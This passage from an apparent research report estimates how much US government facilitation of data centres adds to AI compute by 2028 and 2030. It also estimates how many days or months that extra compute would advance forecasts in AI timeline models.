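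The table omits state tax relief because most states offer it and its national effect is too uncertain to assign to particular campuses. If 1% of the 56 GW depended on tax relief nationally, the American estimate would rise by roughly 0.3 GW after allowing for chips.

### Allowing for chips

Even if no other site would have replaced a helped campus, its chips might have gone to other data centers. For the world, the last factor is the share of the remaining capacity whose chips would otherwise have sat unused or never been made. Call it $c$. For the United States, chips taken from foreign buyers also count as a gain. If foreign buyers would have had a fraction $f$ of the chips taken from others, the American factor is:

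$$c_{\text{US}} = c + f(1-c)$$

The value of $c$ depends on whether chips or powered sites will be scarcer in late 2028. According to Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩，2028年数据中心就过剩了*, SemiAnalysis thinks AI chips are now easier to get than power, but data centers could be in surplus by 2028. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also suggest that memory and logic chips may become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. BNEF and Knight Frank both see power as the limit, but BNEF's forecast runs to 2033, and Knight Frank's estimate of AI capacity is too low to give its view of 2028 much weight.

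The central case assumes a 30% chance that powered sites are the limit. If they are, 80% of the remaining capacity uses chips that would otherwise have been idle. If chips are the limit, larger orders increase production enough to supply 10% of that capacity. The weighted average is 31%, rounded to 30%. If a third of the other buyers are abroad, the factor for the United States is 53%. The low and high cases use 10% and 70% for the world, which become 40% and 80% for the United States.

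### Results for the end of 2028

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left before chips | 0.2 GW | 2.1 GW | 11.2 GW |
| Additional in the US | 0.08 GW | 1.1 GW | 9.0 GW |
| Share of US total | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| Additional in the world | 0.02 GW | 0.6 GW | 7.9 GW |
| Share of world total | 0.01% | 0.4% | 5% |

The American figure is larger than the world figure because some of the chips added in the United States would otherwise have run abroad. The world row includes only the effects of American help, and help from other governments would add to it. Europe 2031 assumes that building more sites does not increase the total number of chips. Under that assumption, $c$ is zero, and facilitation adds 0.7 GW in the United States and nothing worldwide.

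Satellite counts could not confirm a gain this small. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An error of that size at New Carlisle alone could be 0.4 GW, two-thirds of the central estimate for the whole world.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and leaves the others at their central values.

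| Input | Range | US result | World result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity with faster permits | 5–30 GW | 0.5–2.1 GW | 0.3–1.2 GW |
| Share of it not open by then otherwise | 10–35% | 0.7–1.9 GW | 0.4–1.0 GW |
| Share of it not offset by other US sites | 40–80% | 0.8–1.5 GW | 0.5–0.8 GW |
| Chips not taken from other buyers | 10–70% | 0.9–1.7 GW | 0.2–1.5 GW |
| Share of convening sites not open otherwise | 5–40% | 1.1–1.3 GW | 0.6–0.8 GW |

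No other input changes the American result by more than 0.15 GW. For the United States, the most valuable research would count the data centers that got faster permits and measure the months they saved. For the world, the supply of chips matters most, and better information about American permits can't make up for not knowing that supply. The White House event has a small effect on the total unless several of the convening inputs are too low at once, even though it gets far more attention than air permits do.

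### Why the full range is too wide

The high case sets every input to its most favourable value, and the low case sets every input to its least favourable. If four independent inputs each have a 10% chance of being below their low values, all four will be that low only once in 10,000 cases, so the low case is far less likely than any one of its inputs.

A simulation corrects this by drawing a value for every input, multiplying the values, and repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 80% of the results form the range. The draws should be partly correlated, because a severe power shortage would affect several inputs together. More developers would build gas plants and need fast permits, fewer other sites could replace a delayed one, and more chips would be waiting for power. Each round can therefore start by drawing a level of power scarcity and use it to shift all the inputs in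 the same direction.

Faster permits account for about 85% of the central estimate, so a formula for that part approximates what the simulation would find. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its spread is $\sigma_i = \ln(\text{high}/\text{low})/2.56$. With a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of inputs, the spread of their product is:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\rho\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

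The 80% range runs from the central estimate divided by $e^{1.28\sigma}$ to the central estimate multiplied by it.

| Treatment of the inputs | US range | World range |
|---|---|---|
| All low or all high | 0.08–9.0 GW | 0.02–7.9 GW |
| Independent | 0.3–3.8 GW | 0.1–2.9 GW |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.2–5.5 GW | 0.1–4.7 GW |

The correlation of 0.3 is a judgement, but some positive correlation is more realistic than none, so the last row is the better guide. The upper ends of its ranges are slightly too high, because the formula allows percentages above 100%, which a simulation would cap. Large but unlikely effects also skew the range upward, so the mean, or expected value, for the United States is a little over 2 GW, about twice the central estimate.

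### The central case for the end of 2030

Large campuses on or beside federal land could be running by the end of 2030. The central case assumes 4 GW of capacity at these campuses by then, mostly at Portsmouth, where OpenAI has leased about 8 GW. It also assumes that most of the Stargate sites are open.

| Form of help | Helped and running, end of 2030 | Not running there without help | Not offset by other US sites | Left before chips |
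|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | 8 GW | 15% | 20% | 0.24 GW |
| Land | 4 GW | 40% | 20% | 0.32 GW |
| Permits | 35 GW | 10% | 60% | 2.10 GW |
| Guarantees | 2 GW | 5% | 50% | 0.05 GW |
| Purchases | 0.5 GW | 40% | 50% | 0.10 GW |

The share for permits falls by half because a four-month saving affects only the newest capacity, which is a smaller part of four years of building than of two. Convening also adds less per gigawatt because OpenAI and Oracle would have had two more years to find other sites. But chip makers have more time to respond to extra orders, so $c$ rises to 40% for the world, which gives 60% for the United States.

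The result is 1.7 GW in the United States, or 1.0% of the expected total, and 1.1 GW worldwide, or 0.4%. Federal land supplies 11% of the gain before chips, compared with 2% in 2028. But if 8 GW were running on or beside federal land, 70% of it depended on the land, and half of that had no replacement elsewhere in the country, land would contribute 2.8 GW before chips, more than permits do. The American total would rise to 3.2 GW.

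### Effects on chip investment

The estimate could be much too low if government support changes how many chips companies make. The calculation treats each site separately, but chip makers decide how much to expand based on their view of the whole market. In this estimate, world AI capacity grows by about 84 GW over 2027 and 2028. If American support made chip makers confident enough to produce 1% more over those years, the extra 0.8 GW would exceed the central estimate for the world. By 2030 the same 1% would come to about 1.9 GW, and manufacturers would have had time to build new factories.

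Revenue from early capacity can also pay for later capacity. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $6 billion in February 2026 alone and would have grown more with more compute. If a site opens early and customers spend more, the developer can order more chips sooner.

There is little evidence that chip makers' confidence comes from government help. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's C. C. Wei as saying that a cloud provider told him it began work on its power supply five or six years ago. Companies that planned their power so early didn't need recent facilitation to justify ordering chips. When SemiAnalysis cut its chip forecasts in November, slower revenue growth at AI developers and tighter financing ranked ahead of the American midterm elections among the reasons, according to 456X Semi-AI. An effect of 1%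 is still possible, since it would be too small to notice in chip makers' decisions.

### Planned sites that never open

The estimate could also be too high, because many planned data centers will not open. Rystad Energy expects less than half of 262 GW of announced capacity to be built (*The $750 billion buildout*, 2026). Large sites also run late. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention that in April SemiAnalysis flagged a delay at Oracle's New Mexico site, which accounts for about a quarter of the capacity planned at the six later Stargate sites.

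Failures at the Stargate sites alone would barely change the American estimate, which would still be about 1.1 GW if only 2 GW of capacity at the six sites were running at the end of 2028. The estimate would fall to about 0.6 GW if total American AI capacity reached only 70 GW instead of 100 GW and the capacity with faster permits shrank in proportion to new construction. That is still 0.9% of the smaller total, so the percentage is more reliable than the estimate in gigawatts.

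Projects that fail despite government help could do more damage by tying up scarce equipment and grid connections. A developer with official backing may find it easier to reserve turbines or a grid connection, and other developers can't use them while it struggles to find money or a tenant. If failed projects kept power from 2 GW of other US sites that would have opened by the end of 2028, the loss would cancel nearly all of the central estimate for the United States.

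## What the estimate implies for AI timeline models

Timeline models forecast when AI will reach a chosen level of ability, such as writing all of an AI company's code or doing all of its research. The most ambitious target is transformative AI, a loose term for AI that could remake the economy. Most of these models use compute as an input, so extra compute brings the forecast date forward. The central estimate is that government facilitation will have caused 1.1% of American compute at the end of 2028, which moves the forecast date forward by less than a week.

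### From compute to months

Suppose compute starts at $C_0$ and grows by a factor $g$ each year. It reaches a level $L$ after $\ln(L/C_0)/\ln g$ years. If government help makes compute larger by a fraction $x$ at every date, the starting level becomes $C_0(1+x)$, and the number of months saved is:

$$m = 12\,\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln g}$$

With $g = 3.3$, an extra 3% of compute is worth about 0.3 months, 10% about 1 month and 25% about 2.2 months.

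The formula assumes that the added compute grows as fast as the total, which a single campus does not. If help adds 10% this year and nothing afterwards, the addition is 3% of next year's total, which is 3.3 times as large, and it is worth 0.3 months instead of 1. Governments have to keep helping new projects to hold the percentage steady. The central estimate assumes they do, since the American share is 1.1% in 2028 and 1.0% in 2030.

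The growth factor of 3.3 matches Epoch AI's finding that the record for single-site computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though total capacity could grow at a different rate. Spending by individual developers has grown at similar rates. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, and that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because rental prices change.

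Anthropic's rate of growth can't continue until the end of 2028. It would raise annual spending from about $40 billion to $1 trillion, enough to pay for nearly 120 GW at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. That is more than the 100 GW forecast for all American AI.

The forecasts behind the central estimate imply slower growth, with capacity in gigawatts growing by a factor of 1.5 a year in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI's single-site records for computing and power imply that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so compute would grow by a factor of about 2.15 a year. This figure is rough because record sites use newer chips than the average site, but it is probably a better guide to 2028 than 3.3.

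| Yearly growth in compute | Basis | 3% more | 10% more | 25% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Anthropic's spending | 0.3 months | 0.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 3.3 | Largest single site | 0.3 months | 1.0 month | 2.2 months |
| 3.0 | OpenAI's spending | 0.3 months | 1.0 month | 2.4 months |
| 2.15 | Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |

The central estimate for the United States therefore equals three days of compute growth if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and five days if it grows 2.15-fold. The world figure of 0.4% equals one or two days. Even the high case for the United States, in which 9% of compute is additional, equals only 1 to 1.5 months.

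### Adding once or growing faster

A policy that raised the growth rate itself would have a much larger effect over time. If compute grows 3.3x a year, it is 36 times as large after three years. If it grows 3.5x a year, it reaches that level about 1.7 months sooner. The gain is 0.6 months for the level that 3.3x growth reaches after one year, and 3.4 months for the level it reaches after six.

To produce that change, governments would have to add another 6% to compute every year, on top of what they had already added. In the estimate, facilitation's share of compute instead stays roughly flat between 2028 and 2030. Faster permits mostly bring sites forward by a few months, which is a one-time gain for each site. Government help could raise the growth rate if it persuaded chip makers to expand faster year after year, but there is little evidence that it does.

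### When software improves too

AI becomes more capable through better algorithms and training data as well as through hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Many timeline models therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate doesn't depend on the amount of hardware, effective compute grows about 20-fold a year (3.3 × 6). An extra 10% of hardware then amounts to only 0.4 months of growth, and the central estimate to little more than a day.

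But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a standard economic model of research to show what follows. Let $A$ be software efficiency and $E$ the compute spent on experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the response of progress to more experiments, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When $E$ grows steadily, efficiency settles into growing $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast, measured in logarithms. Write $k$ for that ratio. If training and experiments both get 10% more compute, the gain in effective compute is eventually $1+k$ times the gain in hardware. Its growth rate is also $1+k$ times that of hardware, so the two cancel:

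$$m = 12\,\frac{(1+k)\ln(1.1)}{(1+k)\ln g}$$

The value of an extra 10% returns to about one month at $g = 3.3$, however fast software improves.

The gain from extra compute grows over time, because a larger cluster speeds up future software progress but doesn't improve existing algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. With the same labour, 10% more research compute makes software progress 4.4% faster. If efficiency was previously improving sixfold a year, the gain from 10% more hardware is 0.4 months at first, 0.7 months after one year and 1 month after two. This leaves out diminishing returns, which would slow the increase.

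Some algorithms work better in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress in software depends on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs at 2023 compute levels to two such changes: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small if companies measure progress every few months, as they probably do. In Davidson's made-up example, a company's new algorithms are over three times as efficient as last year's in a run of this year's size, but only 2.5 times as efficient in a run of last year's size, so about a quarter of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from the larger run. If the same share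 of the sixfold figure came from larger runs, 10% more hardware would be worth 0.5 months instead of 0.4.

| Assumption about software efficiency | Value of 10% more hardware at $g = 3.3$ |
|---|---|
| Does not change | 1.0 month |
| Improves sixfold a year regardless of hardware | 0.4 months |
| Improves sixfold a year, a quarter of it from larger training runs | 0.5 months |
| Depends on both staff and experiments | 0.8 months |
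| Depends only on experiments | 1.0 month |

The fourth row uses numbers that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, where staff has grown by a factor of 1.6 a year and labour counts for two-thirds of the research input. At those values, efficiency would only double each year, much slower growth than Ho and colleagues found, so the row is a rough guide.

### How much progress still depends on compute

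The latest evidence on training runs supports a low value for extra hardware. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many used far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

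That is a small amount of work for a modern data center. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If the chips at Stargate's Abilene campus ran at 40% of peak speed, they could finish 10²⁶ operations in about three days. A shortage of large campuses therefore probably didn't limit those models. The statement covers most models but not all, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more.

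Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer may run thousands of experiments to find a recipe that it then uses in a fairly small training run. An analyst who looks only at the final runs would then conclude that compute hardly matters, even though finding the recipe depended on it.

Researchers disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent progress came from research compute. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the closest look anyone outside the company has had. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks and that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes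 about 80% of it to help from AI. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, and that accounting for this puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR and Tadepalli could both be partly right, because METR ruled out training compute, while Tadepalli's argument is about research compute.

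The disagreement affects the conversion. If AI labour is replacing experiments as the main source of progress, extra hardware is worth less than the table suggests. If effective compute grew twice as fast in logarithms, for example, an extra 10% would be worth 0.2 months instead of 0.4. If the new AI labour is mostly held up by a lack of chips for its experiments, the value is closer to a month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute. A series of such reports from several companies would help settle the question. Until then, a range of 0.4 to 1 month reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

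### A forecast of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute grew at a similar constant rate over the same period.

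Whitfill and colleagues derived from these two trends and the research model above that time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The derivation requires the time horizon to rise as a fixed power of effective compute, so they checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes with nearly the same algorithms. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between model families and benchmarks, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model was trained. The time horizon levelled off slightly for the largest models, and they don't regard the test as decisive.

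The forecast of future compute combines OpenAI's own projections of its spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, with the assumption that computing per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

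Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls in the slow period. Suppose growth halves in 2028. A milestone due in 2029 then takes two years from 2028 instead of one, so it arrives a year late, while one due in 2032 takes eight years instead of four and arrives four years late.

The delays are sensitive to assumptions. If returns to compute diminish in the way results from the largest models tentatively suggest, a week-long time horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two. If progress depends on human researchers as well as experiments, and the number of researchers keeps growing, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%, a small difference.

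The weakest assumption is that research labour, whether human or AI, never becomes the main limit on progress. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence of the kind of acceleration the model leaves out. The seven-year figure is best read as what would happen if only compute mattered, not as a current forecast.

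The paper is still useful for judging facilitation because it shows that extra compute saves more time when growth is slow. If compute growth halved in logarithmic terms, from a factor of 3.3 a year to 1.8, an extra 10% of compute would equal 1.9 months of growth instead of 1. But the central estimate of the compute added by facilitation would still equal only about a week of growth. Offsetting a slowdown as large as the one in the paper would take many times more compute than governments appear to be adding.

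### Where extra compute enters each model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is among the most detailed public timeline models. It uses effective compute to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Later stages depend on how quickly AI learns to choose good experiments, an ability the group calls research taste.

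Extra compute enters the model as training compute, which raises effective compute directly, and as experiment compute, which speeds up software progress. In most of the simulations, most of the progress towards human-level AI comes from software. Extra experiment compute could therefore matter more than extra training compute, especially after AI has automated coding, when experiment compute becomes a bottleneck.

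As the AI Futures Project describes it, Epoch AI's GATE model starts with an estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI, then models how AI automates a growing share of research tasks. It includes compute for training, for experiments and for running the AI systems that do the research. With median settings, its estimate for human-level AI is 2034.

More recent work at Epoch AI suggests that compute for running AI researchers could have limited value. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* finds that the difficulty of splitting research into parallel tasks could delay runaway progress even after companies automate AI research. If a task depends on another's result, a second million AI researchers would not finish it much sooner.

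| Model | Where to enter extra compute |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | The leading developer's training and experiment compute |
| GATE | Training, experiments and running AI researchers |
| METR's simplified model | The growth of compute |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The growth of one developer's research compute |
| Three-parameter coding model | Nowhere |

The METR model in the table comes from *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which simplifies the AI Futures Model. The model assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Its predicted date is most sensitive to how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly automation increases with effective compute. The other inputs have modest effects.

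The last row refers to a method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which estimates how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolates the trend until the speedup is large enough to replace programmers. If the speedup is 2 in August 2026, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and the target is 20, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Compute growth is included in the doubling time rather than entered separately, so an analyst would have to subtract the months from the final date by hand.

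These forecasts have changed much more in 2026 than facilitation could change them. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than expected. By August, the three forecasters' medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, a 26-month spread that is over 100 times the shift implied by the central estimate.

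In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts again after METR's assessment. They all now expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, will arrive in 2027. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration, the median arrival date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They warn that they wrote the update quickly and it may contain errors.

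If these dates are right, capacity that opens in late 2028 comes too late to affect the milestone. What matters is the capacity that government help adds in 2027, mostly through faster permits. Applying the same method to the end of 2027, with 22 GW of new capacity and a four-month saving on about a quarter of it, gives roughly 0.6 GW, or 0.9% of the American total, which would also bring the milestone forward by a few days.

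All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Kaplan's post responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies stop at agreed limits on capability until they can monitor their models well enough. More compute might then get a company to the next limit sooner, but the company would have to wait there, and the date of the next stage would depend on progress in safety research. Extra campuses would speed up that research only if companies used them for it.

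### One developer's compute

Total world or national compute can be misleading because no single developer uses all of it. Milestones depend on how much compute the leading developer can use for research, or on the size of its largest training run.

Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 4.7 GW at $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. If Anthropic alone gained the use of a new 1 GW campus, its compute would rise by about a fifth, equal to 1.7 months of growth at its rate of 4x a year. The same campus is only 1.5% of the world total, so a calculation based on that total would give a gain of 0.15 months.

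The larger figure still has to pass the tests for additionality, and if chips are scarce, the developer's extra chips would otherwise have gone to a rival. Facilitation could therefore change which company reaches a milestone first without changing the date much. If governments mainly help companies that are behind, the leader could end up with fewer chips, which could delay the milestone.

Developers can also change the size of their training runs without new hardware. In one variant of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of a developer's research compute and experiments use the rest. The developer could double its largest run by moving another tenth of its research compute from experiments to training, which would reduce the compute for experiments by 11%. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a doubling equals seven months of growth in training compute.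 A few percent more compute from government help would have a much smaller effect.

Compute used to serve customers advances research only indirectly, by bringing in revenue. A developer's additional compute therefore matters less for timelines if most of it goes to running existing models.

However, bringing a site forward can have a lasting effect on research. Suppose a developer gets a 20% increase in research compute four months early, and then has the same amount it would have had anyway. By Tadepalli's formula, its software progress is about 8.5% faster during those four months, so it gains roughly a third of a month of progress. It keeps the algorithms it found early, even after its extra compute advantage ends.

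### When help could matter more

For the expected effect on American compute at the end of 2028, an analyst should use the mean of about 2% instead of the central estimate of 1.1%. A 2% addition equals about ten days of growth at 2.15x per year. The time gained is also spread unevenly across scenarios, and the scenarios with the largest additions tend to be those where each percentage point equals the most time.

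A collapse in private finance is the clearest example of how the same increase in growth saves more time when growth is slow. Suppose lenders withdrew, compute growth fell to a factor of 1.3 a year, and government guarantees then raised it to 1.5. Compute would reach the level otherwise expected after three years about 13 months sooner. The same increase of 0.2 saved only 1.7 months when growth started from a factor of 3.3.

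That example requires a much larger government programme than any now in place, and the White House has ruled out a bailout. It also assumes that the problem is a lack of finance. If lenders withdrew because customers had stopped paying for AI, government-guaranteed data centers might stand half empty. A leading developer that still had money could also rent chips cheaply from failed rivals, so its research compute might fall much less than the national total.

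Government help would also matter more in a severe power shortage. If powered sites are the limit in late 2028 and the other central inputs are unchanged, the addition rises to about 1.8 GW in the United States, a gain of nine days, and to 1.7 GW worldwide. But a shortage would raise those other inputs too, moving the result towards the high case of 9 GW and a gain of about a month and a half.

Even then, the chips have to reach a developer that would use them for research. A data center campus that serves the customers of a company far from the frontier could add a gigawatt to the national total and barely change the date of the first automated researcher.
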